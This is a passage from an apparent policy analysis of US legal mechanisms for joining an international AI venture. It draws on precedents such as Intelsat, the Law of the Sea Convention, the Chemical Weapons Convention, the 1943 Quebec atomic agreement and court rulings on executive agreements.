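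Negotiations over a permanent agreement opened in February 1969 with 98 countries attending. They tested the government's authority over Comsat, which wanted to remain manager. The State Department cared more about keeping Intelsat together and was willing to concede more. Some observers suspected Comsat of dragging out the talks because the interim terms favored it.

The State Department largely got its way without having to establish that it had the power to instruct Comsat. The parties to the main agreement were governments, and Comsat's position as manager depended on that agreement. Once the governments had settled on new terms, Comsat had to accept them or lose that position. The US government probably had less control over day-to-day votes in the committee, where Comsat had the staff and the technical knowledge.

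### The case for a single manager

The main defense of the arrangement was speed. Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the agreements existed, and the satellite went into orbit in April 1965, eight months after the signing. A new international secretariat would have had to hire its first engineers in those eight months. During the later negotiations, American officials argued that no such secretariat could run the technical side as efficiently or cheaply as Comsat.

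Intelsat's early record gives this some support. It reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Between 1964 and 1971 its membership grew from 19 to 82, and the capacity of a single satellite rose from 240 circuits to 4,000. However, Intelsat missed the 1964 agreement's target of basic global coverage in late 1967.

The speed argument justifies making Comsat the manager, but it is a much weaker reason for also giving Comsat a majority of the votes. An experienced contractor could have built the satellites just as quickly while answering to a board it did not control. The negotiators eventually agreed to a similar arrangement, which kept Comsat's engineers at work for several more years but reduced the American share of the votes.

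### The 1971 agreements

The United States had accepted from the start that the first terms were temporary. The 1964 agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the US government to call a conference on them. Forethought argues that the United States accepted this to get a quick agreement on favorable terms, and both sides expected Europe's bargaining position to improve with time.

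At the conference, Leonard Marks, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States had never used its veto and never would. A European spokesman asked why, in that case, Marks wanted a veto in the text. The talks stayed deadlocked until early 1970, when Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. Delegates approved the final text by 73 votes to none in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

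| Subject | 1964 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the satellites | The members jointly | Intelsat, as a legal person |
| American vote | 61 percent, with a minimum of 50.6 | Based on use, with a maximum of 40 percent |
| Manager | Comsat | A Director General, after a transition of up to six years |
| Rival satellite systems | Members in effect agreed not to authorize any | Allowed after consultation, if they avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat |

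The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) replaced the single committee with three bodies. Governments met in an Assembly of Parties, and the operating bodies met in a Meeting of Signatories. Each member had one vote in both, and matters of substance needed two-thirds of those present and voting. Forethought describes voting in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by use, but Article VIII gives each signatory one vote. The assembly dealt with general policy, mostly through recommendations. A Board of Governors of about 20 people controlled satellites, contracts, budgets and charges, and its votes were still weighted.

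No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes, and any excess was split equally among the others. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. An American governor with the full 40 percent could block the first route alone, but needed three allies to be sure of blocking the second. On a board of 20, for example, 17 governors could outvote the United States.

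The American share kept shrinking as other countries used the system more. By 1988 Comsat's investment share was 26.42 percent, still the largest of any member. Its vote was about the same size, so it could no longer block a decision alone by either route.

Comsat lost its management role more gradually. It kept doing the technical work under contract, first alongside a Secretary General who handled administration and then under a Director General. Intelsat had to have its own executive staff within six years, by February 1979. Even then, the Director General was supposed to contract out technical work wherever practicable, so Comsat could still compete for it.

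### How far the commitment bound US regulators

A dispute in the 1980s over satellites that competed with Intelsat showed what the United States had committed to. It began with American companies whose domestic satellites could also reach Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean. In 1981 the State Department advised the FCC to let these satellites carry international traffic only if Intelsat could not provide the service, or if using Intelsat would be clearly uneconomical or impractical.

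The FCC later licensed a service between the United States and Jamaica on the ground that Intelsat cost more. Comsat sued, and in 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington set the license aside. The court held that a higher price alone did not make Intelsat "uneconomical", because the law was meant to protect Intelsat from price competition. Intelsat's assembly had cleared the same service a year earlier. In this case the 1962 statute, as the court read it, restrained American regulators more than Intelsat's other members did.

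The commitment gave Intelsat less protection from companies that wanted to compete across the oceans. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest if they sold capacity outright or on long leases and did not connect to the public telephone network. Officials estimated that these limits would shield 90 percent of Intelsat's revenue from direct competition. The FCC agreed in 1985 and indicated that it would find significant economic harm only if Intelsat's existence was at risk.

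Rein and Frank thought this went too far. They argued that the United States had promised to support the purposes of the agreement as a whole, including uniform prices and service to poor countries, and that heavy competition on the busiest routes would defeat those purposes. They also doubted that the 1984 decision would hold up under the appeals court's reasoning. They partly acknowledged the weak points in their case. Intelsat's findings on economic harm were only recommendations, and it had never found against a proposed system. Congress had also endorsed the President's conditions in 1985, in the same law that reaffirmed support for Intelsat. As of 1989 no court had reviewed the decision, although another member could have taken the United States to binding arbitration.

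The agreement required US officials to consult Intelsat, justify their decisions and keep the new companies out of Intelsat's main business. But the United States could still decide for itself, in the first instance, how much harm to Intelsat was acceptable.

### Privatization by statute

Congress went much further in the ORBIT Act of 2000, which added a new title to the 1962 act. ORBIT's stated purpose was to create a competitive satellite market by "fully privatizing" Intelsat and Inmarsat. By then, wealthy members had mostly lost interest in Intelsat. Regional satellites and fiber-optic cables had taken much of its business, and with the Cold War over, Washington had less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries.

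Congress could not rewrite an agreement among more than a hundred governments, so it used access to American customers as leverage. The act directed the President and the FCC to secure Intelsat's privatization by April 1, 2001. If Intelsat missed the deadline or privatized in a way that harmed competition, the act required the FCC to restrict, deny or revoke permission for many of Intelsat's services in the United States. Until it privatized, Intelsat could not offer additional services, and the United States had to oppose its requests for new orbital positions to provide them. Services that national security agencies needed were exempt.

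The new company would have to operate under ordinary national law, without Intelsat's immunities, and its former members would have to give up most of their ownership. Comsat also lost its special position. American users could buy capacity directly from Intelsat as soon as the act passed, and after privatization the government could no longer require any company to represent the United States there. The clause requiring arrangements for foreign participation, which had helped support the President's authority to make the agreements, lapsed the day the act became law.

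Intelsat's members privatized it in 2001.

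## The treaty route and the Law of the Sea Convention

Neither of the Intelsat agreements went to the Senate. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea went to the Senate in October 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on it. Most of the convention deals with navigation, fishing and coastal rights, but its 1982 text provided for an international mining company, the Enterprise, which could have called on private firms for technology and on member governments for money. A treaty to set up a jointly owned AI developer would need the Senate's consent to a similar arrangement.

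### From signature to ratification

According to Mulligan, presidents generally negotiate treaties without consulting the Senate, so senators usually influence the terms only after the text is settled. The United States never signed the 1982 convention, but on July 29, 1994, it signed a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules. President Clinton sent both texts to the Senate that October.

The Foreign Relations Committee then did nothing with them for nine years. Jesse Helms, who opposed the convention, chaired the committee for most of that time. The committee held hearings in October 2003, and the Congressional Research Service dates its first vote, 19 to 0 in favor, to February 25, 2004. The full Senate did not act before that Congress ended, so the convention went back to the committee, which had to start again. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of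 the Sea* (2007) records a second favorable vote, 17 to 4, on October 31, 2007.

On the floor, senators consider a treaty's text first and then a resolution of ratification, to which they attach any conditions. They often skip the first stage by unanimous consent. Opponents can prolong the debate unless enough senators vote to end it. The Congressional Research Service notes that postponing a treaty indefinitely takes two-thirds of the votes, the same share needed to approve it. A minority can therefore block a treaty but can't remove it from consideration, so it can stay pending for decades.

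The conditions include reservations, which change what the United States is obliged to do; understandings, which interpret a provision; and declarations, which state a position. The Law of the Sea Convention forbids most reservations, so the committee's 2007 resolution used 26 declarations and understandings, plus five conditions about amendments. One declaration excluded disputes over military activities from binding settlement. Another made nearly all of the convention non-self-executing.

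The fifth condition committed the government to handling certain amendments to the mining rules in line with the Constitution's treaty clause. These amendments take effect for every member a year after three-quarters of the members ratify them. An American delegate could block such an amendment at an earlier stage, but otherwise it could bind the United States without a Senate vote. Senators would probably want the same commitment for an AI treaty whose members could revise its safety rules later.

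If the Senate had consented and the President had then deposited the formal instruments with the UN Secretary-General, both texts would have taken effect for the United States 30 days later.

### The Enterprise and what became of it

The convention created the International Seabed Authority to regulate mining beyond national jurisdiction, with the Enterprise as its mining arm. Under the 1982 text, a company that wanted a mine site had to propose an area large enough for two. The Authority would license one half to the company and reserve the other for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

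President Reagan asked for changes to the draft convention in January 1982. He wanted a voting system that reflected members' economic interests and contributions, and he warned that the Senate would not accept compulsory transfer of private technology. He also objected to amendments that could bind the United States without its approval. The other governments did not meet enough of these demands, so the United States voted against the convention that April and Reagan refused to sign it. In 1983, he announced that the country would still follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea.

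Britain and other allies shared American concerns about mining. Preparations under President George H. W. Bush led to the 1994 agreement, which gave the United States most of what it had asked for.

| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to supply it to the Enterprise on commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market | No compulsory transfer; the Enterprise buys it or enters joint ventures |
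| Finance | Governments lend half the cost of the Enterprise's first mine, interest-free, and guarantee loans for the rest | Governments owe the Enterprise nothing |
| US seat on the 36-member Council | Only as the largest consumer of the minerals | Permanent |
| Changing the mining system | A review conference could eventually impose changes by a three-quarters vote | No such conference |

According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, any decision that created a substantive obligation for the United States, or had budgetary implications, would need American consent. That is broadly right, but the protection comes from several rules. The Council makes its most important decisions by consensus, so any member can block them. On other matters of substance, it can vote if consensus fails, but a majority within any one group of members can stop a proposal. The American group has four seats,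 so the United States would need the support of two of the other three members to block a proposal this way. Its protection on budgetary matters depends on a seat on the Finance Committee, which is guaranteed only while the Authority depends on members' contributions.

By 1994 the Enterprise had lost its claim to others' technology and money, and it has still not mined anything. Most NATO members joined the convention only after these changes. Allies had reopened a finished treaty largely to satisfy the United States, which then did not join. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could reasonably ask for some sign of Senate support before making similar concessions.

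### The case for joining and the case against

By 2007 the convention had support from President George W. Bush, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, every living head of the Navy, past or present, the oil industry and several environmental groups. The committee's majority argued that it would protect the Navy's right to pass through foreign straits and coastal waters and strengthen American claims to seabed resources, including an Arctic shelf that might run 600 nautical miles from the coast. The majority also argued that joining would give the United States a vote in bodies that were already making decisions without it.

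Senators Jim DeMint and David Vitter wrote the minority views. They made six specific complaints:

- The Authority would collect fees from seabed miners and up to 7 percent of the value of some offshore oil and gas.
- The United States would pay 22 percent of the Authority's costs and have one vote among more than 150 in its assembly.
- The UN Secretary-General could choose arbitrators in disputes involving the United States.
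- A tribunal might decide for itself what counted as a military activity, whatever the Senate declared.
- The pollution rules could reach activities on land and serve as a back door to the Kyoto climate agreement.
- The convention might restrict intelligence gathering, for example by making submarines surface in foreign coastal waters.

The first two objections are overstated. The oil and gas payments apply only beyond 200 nautical miles and only after five years of production. The assembly cannot set contributions without a recommendation from the Finance Committee, where the United States would have been able to object. The Senate committee's majority also replied that the convention's binding dispute procedures would not cover American pollution from land or intelligence work at sea.

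The complaint about tribunals has held up better. In 2019, after Russian coast guard ships had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, the convention's tribunal made its own preliminary assessment of whether this was a military activity and treated it as closer to law enforcement. Russia had not claimed the exclusive right to decide what counts as a military activity, whereas the Senate's declaration would have claimed that right for the United States. But the convention does not clearly give any member that right, and judges might not accept the claim.

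DeMint and Vitter also quoted Reagan's diary for June 29, 1982, in which he recorded a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The entry weakens the claim that the 1994 changes would have satisfied him, but it does little to show whether the revised convention was a good bargain.

The convention did not reach the Senate floor. The day after the committee's second vote, The Washington Times (2007) reported that Republican leaders were collecting signatures from 34 senators, enough to defeat the convention, in the hope of putting off a vote. Opponents reached 34 during another attempt in July 2012, and supporters again gave up on a vote. Thirty-four senators can stop a treaty by signing a letter, so opponents of this one did not have to defend a vote against the Navy's position.

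### Mining licenses without the treaty

Congress had created another option in 1980 with the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to explore and mine the international seabed. The act was meant to be an interim measure until a treaty came into force. On April 24, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up these licenses, aiming for American leadership "both within and beyond national jurisdiction", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025). He also told them to work with allies and to study whether some benefits could be shared internationally, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025).

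Companies responded quickly. By October 2026, they had sought or obtained US rights to an area of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. It was about half the size of the area the international community had already set aside there for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some of these claims overlap with areas under contract to the Authority or reserved for developing countries, and some overlap with each other.

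The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is furthest along. NOAA has certified its exploration application, the first certification under the 1980 act since Trump took office. Two conservation groups sued over it on September 30, 2026, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the act requires it to publish, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) explains. The company expected a decision on its license and its commercial mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). (The first US exploration leases, which Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported in November, cover federal waters, where the Authority has no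 role.)

Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially under either system, so it is too early to say which works better. The American system has attracted applications much faster. But the convention bars its members from recognizing mining rights acquired outside the Authority, so a US license may offer little protection in a dispute with a company from a member country.

That weakness would matter less in AI. A mining company needs other countries to respect its claim, but a developer that already has the chips and the model weights can keep training without anyone's recognition. The United States would therefore give up less by working outside a shared AI body.

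### Twenty-eight conditions for chemical weapons

The Senate has approved treaties that set up international bodies with intrusive powers. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and opens private chemical plants to international inspectors. President Clinton submitted it to the Senate in November 1993. Its supporters called off a vote in September 1996 because they expected to lose. The Senate approved it on April 24, 1997, by 74 to 26, with 28 conditions. The United States ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect.

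Several of the conditions limited what the United States would share:

- No sample that inspectors took in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.
- The annual US contribution could not normally exceed $25 million, with adjustments for inflation.
- Officials had to remove sensitive details from any intelligence they gave the new organization.
- The President had to certify that the convention did not require weaker US export controls.
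- If a plant's owner refused entry, the government had to get a search warrant.

Senators voted down five tougher conditions, one of which would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. Clinton also made promises as concessions outside the resolution. He told Trent Lott, the majority leader, that he would be prepared to withdraw the United States from the convention if other countries used its provisions on technical cooperation to spread chemical weapons technology. He also agreed to merge the government's independent arms control agency into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted. Congress took another 18 months to pass the implementing law, which let the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

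The Chemical Weapons Convention still achieved its main purpose in the United States, which destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023. The Senate's conditions mostly restricted the movement of samples, secrets and money, which mattered less for destroying weapons than it would for an AI venture set up to share such things. If senators barred model weights from leaving the country, capped the budget and kept every export control in place, the partners could end up with votes in an organization with very little to share.

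### Whether a treaty is harder to leave

In practice, a Senate vote does little to make the American commitment more durable, so allies have less reason to accept all this. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and through the 19th century Congress and the president treated withdrawal as a shared power. During the 20th century, Mulligan writes, presidents came to withdraw from treaties alone.

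The main challenge came when Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued over President Carter's 1978 decision to end the defense treaty with Taiwan. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without a majority opinion. Four justices called the dispute a political question. Justice Powell thought it premature because the Senate had not formally opposed the President, and Justice Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the narrower ground that presidents decide which governments to recognize. The decision did not establish that a President may withdraw from a treaty alone, but lower courts have since relied on the four justices' reasoning to dismiss similar cases, including one that 32 members of Congress brought in 2002 over withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

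To prevent a repeat with NATO, Congress passed a defense law in December 2023 that forbids the President to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars the use of federal funds for an unauthorized withdrawal. It answers Powell's objection, since Congress has now taken a position. But in 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that only the President can withdraw from treaties and that Congress cannot restrict this power by statute. That opinion concerned a law requiring 120 days' notice before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights. The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, which have not ruled on the NATO law.

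By the executive branch's own reasoning, a congressional-executive agreement might be harder for a President to leave than a treaty. In 2018 the same office concluded that the President could withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement without asking Congress, but it reasoned that the statute authorizing such an agreement could restrict withdrawal. The 1948 law that let the United States join the World Health Organization, for instance, provides for a year's notice, and the first Trump administration followed it when it announced a withdrawal in 2020. The office could, however, extend its 2020 view to these agreements.

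On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 organizations. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. Many of those 31 are UN offices or funds without their own treaties, and for them the order means ending participation and funding "to the extent permitted by law". But the list also includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, an Article II treaty that the Senate approved in 1992. The President cited his authority under the Constitution and US law in general terms and did not ask for a Senate vote.

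The exit clause may protect partners better than Senate consent does. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a year's notice of withdrawal, while the first Intelsat agreement required three months. A President who ignored an agreed notice period would break international law, whichever form the agreement took. Partners in an AI venture could ask for several years' notice and a rule that a departing member pays its share of contracts already signed.

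## The wartime atomic agreement with Britain, made by the President alone

President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on August 19, 1943, to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Neither asked a legislature to approve it, so Roosevelt gave Britain a veto over the use of the weapon on his signature alone. The agreement had no exit clause.

### What Roosevelt promised

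The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) is little more than a page long and refers to the bomb project by its British code name, Tube Alloys. In it, the two leaders promised that their countries would never use the weapon against each other and that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". Neither country could share information about the project with anyone else unless both agreed. These rights were mutual, but Britain's were worth more at first because the United States was doing most of the production.

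In recognition of that burden, Britain gave up most of its commercial claims. The President would set the terms for Britain's share of any postwar industrial advantages, and Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President considered "fair and just". Churchill defended the clause in Parliament in 1954, saying he had been sure that the United States would never find it worthwhile to keep a monopoly of commercial atomic energy, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of parliamentary debates.

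A Combined Policy Committee in Washington supervised the work. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada had not signed the agreement. The committee agreed on the work program, allocated scarce materials and equipment, and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. It had no voting rule and remained under the governments' control.

The agreement split information into three tiers. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could fully exchange research with counterparts working on the same part of the project in the other country. The two countries could share information on designing, building and running large plants only under special arrangements that the committee approved. A similar split in an AI venture would let partners' researchers compare results freely while a committee decided, case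 by case, who could learn how to run the training.

At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill recorded that military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, quotes this understanding in a history he wrote for his colleagues (Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*).

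The United States obtained Britain's consent before using the bomb. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee at the Pentagon on July 4, 1945, that the British government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan, according to the committee's minutes. The United States bombed Hiroshima about a month later.

### An agreement that Congress did not see

According to Hansard, Churchill told Parliament in April 1954 that the agreement had been too secret to reveal, so ratification "did not arise here or in the United States". Even the British War Cabinet knew only that an agreement existed, not its terms.

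Britain's treaty database lists the agreement, under the title *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), as in force from the day of signature, and the State Department eventually printed it in its official treaty series. But in January 1948 Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett described the wartime arrangements to Congress as "mysterious under-cover arrangements of no definable status" (Lovett 1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*). The agreement cites no statute, so it is best classed as a sole executive agreement, resting on the President's powers as commander in chief and in foreign affairs.

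Under the Case-Zablocki Act, a President who signed the same text today would have to report it to Congress the following month, even if it were classified.

### How the sharing stopped

After Japan surrendered, the partners tried to replace the wartime terms. President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation". Talks on the new terms had broken down by April 1946.

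Arneson gives several reasons. The UN Charter requires members to register new international agreements, so a revised deal might have become public while the UN was discussing international control of atomic energy. Britain had also announced that it would build large plutonium reactors, and American officials doubted that they should help put them in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime projects for the joint effort and was entitled to the results. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant plans for a reactor.

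Congress then wrote this reluctance into the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, which became law on August 1. The act barred exchanges of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. It also barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from supplying bomb fuel to any foreign government.

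The act also created a category called restricted data, which covered information on weapons, the production of their fuel and atomic power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with reason to believe it would give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to ten years in prison.

Section 8 let an international agreement override the act only if it was made after the act and was either a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress". The Quebec Agreement met neither condition. Because it predated the act, a later vote by Congress to approve it would not have been enough, and Truman would have had to negotiate a new agreement and submit it for approval.

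McMahon had chaired the Senate committee that wrote the bill. Churchill showed him the Quebec Agreement at the British Embassy in Washington on January 8, 1952. Two years later, Churchill told Parliament that McMahon had immediately replied that there would have been no act if he and his colleagues had known of the agreement. Churchill is the only source for that remark, and he was defending himself against the charge that he had failed to get information from the Americans. A public statement by McMahon, also in Hansard, is better evidence. In it he confirmed that nobody had told his committee the nature of the wartime agreements, but he did not say that the committee would have written a different law.

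The executive branch had been withholding plant designs for months before the act passed, so the act cannot be the only reason the sharing stopped. But it took the decision away from the President. Attlee told Parliament that he had assumed the Truman administration would tell its supporters in Congress about the agreement. His government could hardly have published the agreement without betraying Washington's trust. Secrecy had allowed Roosevelt to make the promise quickly, but it also kept Britain from appealing openly to the legislators who were about to undercut that promise.

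### Giving up the veto

The 1946 act did not mention Britain's veto over using the bomb. By November 1947, two Republican senators with authority over the subject, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, had known about the veto for some time. They met Lovett and James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, to discuss it. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Lovett proposed scrapping the veto clause and removing any other embarrassing arrangements from the record. Lovett also wanted most of Britain's uranium stockpile moved to Canada.

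Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the American aid program to rebuild Europe. Vandenberg said at the end of the meeting that he was satisfied with Lovett's plan, but would feel bound to propose conditions on aid to Britain if the plan failed. The State Department hurried the talks to keep the atomic dispute out of the debate, as Lovett explained in a telegram that December (Lovett 1947, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*).

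At the Combined Policy Committee's December 10, 1947 meeting, Lovett proposed recording any new deal as an agreed minute of the committee. Britain had suggested much the same thing in April 1946, and the American members had objected that it would still have to go to the UN. The change suggests that the Americans had objected partly for convenience.

The minute of January 7, 1948, known as the modus vivendi, replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the consent clause. Lovett told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that his legal advisers considered it an informal, interim arrangement that did not need Senate approval. The United States would get all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, plus 250 tons that had been on the way to Britain. Britain would run down its stockpile of about 3,200 tons, though its negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any uranium. In return,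 the United States would exchange information with Britain in nine areas, as far as US law allowed, and Lovett said the United States stood to learn more than it gave.

Churchill later accused Attlee's government of abandoning the agreement, and Attlee blamed the McMahon Act. Churchill had the better case on the veto, which Attlee's government agreed to end even though the act had left it in place. Attlee's defense was stronger on information, because no British government could have made American officials break US law.

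Roosevelt could, on his own authority, give Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb because the decision to use it was already his. He needed neither money nor legislation to keep that promise. But the promise to share information depended on hundreds of officials and scientists whose conduct Congress could regulate, and a single statute left little of the partnership. Similarly, a President might be able to promise an ally a say in how the armed forces use an AI model, but not access to the model's weights.

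Attlee tried to recover part of the veto in December 1950, after Truman's press conference remarks raised fears that the United States might use the bomb in China. Truman told him privately that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put that in writing, and Truman replied that a man's word "wasn't made any better by writing it down" (Jessup 1950, *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*). The next day Truman's advisers drafted a weaker public statement, expressing only the President's wish to keep the Prime Minister informed. American officials then persuaded the British to delete the original assurance from the minutes the two sides exchanged, though Britain kept it in its own files.

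### Sharing returns by statute

Congress reopened atomic cooperation in stages. In October 1951, *An Act To amend the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as amended* allowed officials to share certain restricted data, but only after a presidential determination and notice to the Joint Committee. Hansard records Churchill telling Parliament in July 1954 that American law still bound the President and all his officials, but that President Eisenhower had proposed far-reaching changes. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that August and widened cooperation with close military allies in 1958.

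| Law | What officials could share | What Congress reserved for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 amendment | Some restricted data, but not weapon designs | Notice to the Joint Committee |
| 1954 act | Civil technology; for military allies, also the size, weight and effects of weapons | 30 days' review by the Joint Committee before an agreement took effect |
| 1958 amendments | Weapon designs, materials and some parts, for allies that had already made substantial progress on weapons of their own | 60 days' review, during which both houses could block an agreement by concurrent resolution |

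Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and it was the only ally that met the 1958 standard. The two governments signed the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3, 1958, one day after Eisenhower signed the amendments. Lawmakers had shortened the review to 30 days for the rest of that Congress, and the agreement took effect on August 4. It covered weapon designs and the sale of a submarine reactor. Britain did not regain its old veto, and each government could decline to share anything it thought would put its own security at unreasonable risk.

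The Quebec Agreement lasted less than four and a half years, while the 1958 agreement is still in force. In 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from the part that had needed periodic renewal. The 1958 agreement has lasted longer partly because Britain by then had weapons of its own and knowledge to offer in return. The statute also helped, because American officials no longer had to choose between keeping a promise to Britain and obeying Congress.

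The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress could not block executive action without giving the President a chance to veto the measure, so Congress had to change how it reviewed these agreements. Since 1985, it has needed a joint resolution, which the President can veto, to stop an agreement of this kind. Opponents may therefore need two-thirds of both houses, whereas 34 senators can defeat an Article II treaty. A similar law for AI would make it much easier for a President to conclude sharing agreements, but only on terms Congress had set beforehand.

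The 1954 act also lets the President arrange nonmilitary atomic cooperation with a group of nations by agreement, as long as the agreement meets the act's ordinary conditions (*42 U.S.C. § 2154*). Frontier AI would not fit that model neatly, since the same weights can serve civilian and military purposes.

### What courts have said about sole executive agreements

No court ruled on the Quebec Agreement while it was in force. The main Supreme Court cases on sole executive agreements concern money that people or governments claimed from one another.

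When Roosevelt recognized the Soviet government in 1933, the Soviets gave the United States their claims to Russian assets held in America, including money that a nationalized metal company had deposited with a New York banker. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could sue for the money even if New York's policy was against it. The agreement did not need the Senate's consent, because the President had authority to recognize the Soviet government and settle the claims that went with recognition.

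*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) concerned the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran. The United States agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. An engineering firm owed more than $3 million by Iran's atomic energy agency objected. The Court found no statute that specifically authorized the President to suspend the claims, but it upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted such settlements. It stressed that it was not recognizing an unlimited presidential power to settle claims.

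In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court went a little further. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Nazi period. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to steer claims on such policies to a German foundation. By five votes to four, the Court set aside the California law because it interfered with the President's approach, even though the agreement did not expressly override state law.

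These rulings show that a President can make binding agreements alone and that some of those agreements displace state law. The rulings give much weaker support to an agreement creating a long-lived technology venture. A claims settlement usually ends a dispute, and Congress has long accepted the practice. An AI venture would need money every year and would affect private companies, export rules and foreign investment, all subjects on which Congress has legislated. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court said the claims cases covered a narrow set of circumstances and refused to extend them to a presidential order that state courts reopen criminal cases.

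A sole executive agreement is weakest when it conflicts with a federal statute. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an agreement with Canada on imports of seed potatoes, partly because the executive had bypassed a procedure Congress had required. The Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds and did not decide the constitutional question.

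The executive branch reads its powers more broadly. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department has relied on Article II alone for several recent agreements, usually citing the President's powers as commander in chief and over the "conduct of foreign relations". One, with Italy, concerns the protection of classified information, which an AI venture would also need. The Constitution does not expressly mention a foreign relations power. The Supreme Court has referred to one in upholding executive agreements, but has sometimes described it as shared with Congress and has not defined its limits.

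The Quebec Agreement would be a poor precedent in court if government lawyers cited it as an example of a President sharing control of a technology without Congress. *Dames & Moore* relied on Congress's acceptance of a practice it knew about, and Congress could not have accepted an agreement that most of its members had never heard of. When the senators responsible for atomic energy learned of the veto, they pressed the executive branch to end it.

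## How Congress controls money and votes: the World Bank and ITER

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if Congress appropriates it. Roosevelt could promise Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb without an appropriation, but a development bank or a fusion laboratory needs funding for decades. Congress has used its control of that funding to decide how far the United States commits itself and, at the World Bank, how American representatives vote.

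### Why American promises of money are conditional

Congress passed the first version of the Antideficiency Act in 1870 because departments had been spending their budgets early and then asking for more. The act bars individual officials from spending or committing more than Congress has appropriated and, unless another law allows it, from committing the government to a payment before an appropriation exists. An agency can suspend or dismiss an official who does either, and a knowing and willful violation can bring up to two years in prison. Prosecutions are almost unknown, but agencies must report every violation to the President and Congress.

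American negotiators therefore make payments under international agreements "subject to the availability of appropriated funds", or similar words. An official could violate the act simply by signing an unconditional ten-year payment schedule. With the condition, the United States promises to pay only what Congress provides, and a partner may have no legal complaint if Congress provides nothing.

Congress can avoid this problem by passing a law that allows a commitment in advance, as it did in 1945 for the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

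### The Bretton Woods Agreements Act

Delegates from 44 countries drafted the charters of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The Fund would lend to countries short of foreign currency, and the Bank would lend for reconstruction and development. President Truman signed the Bretton Woods Agreements Act on July 31, 1945, after the House had passed it by 345 to 18 and the Senate by 61 to 16. The Senate vote exceeded the two-thirds majority needed for a treaty, but an ordinary statute let both houses approve membership and provide the money in the same vote.

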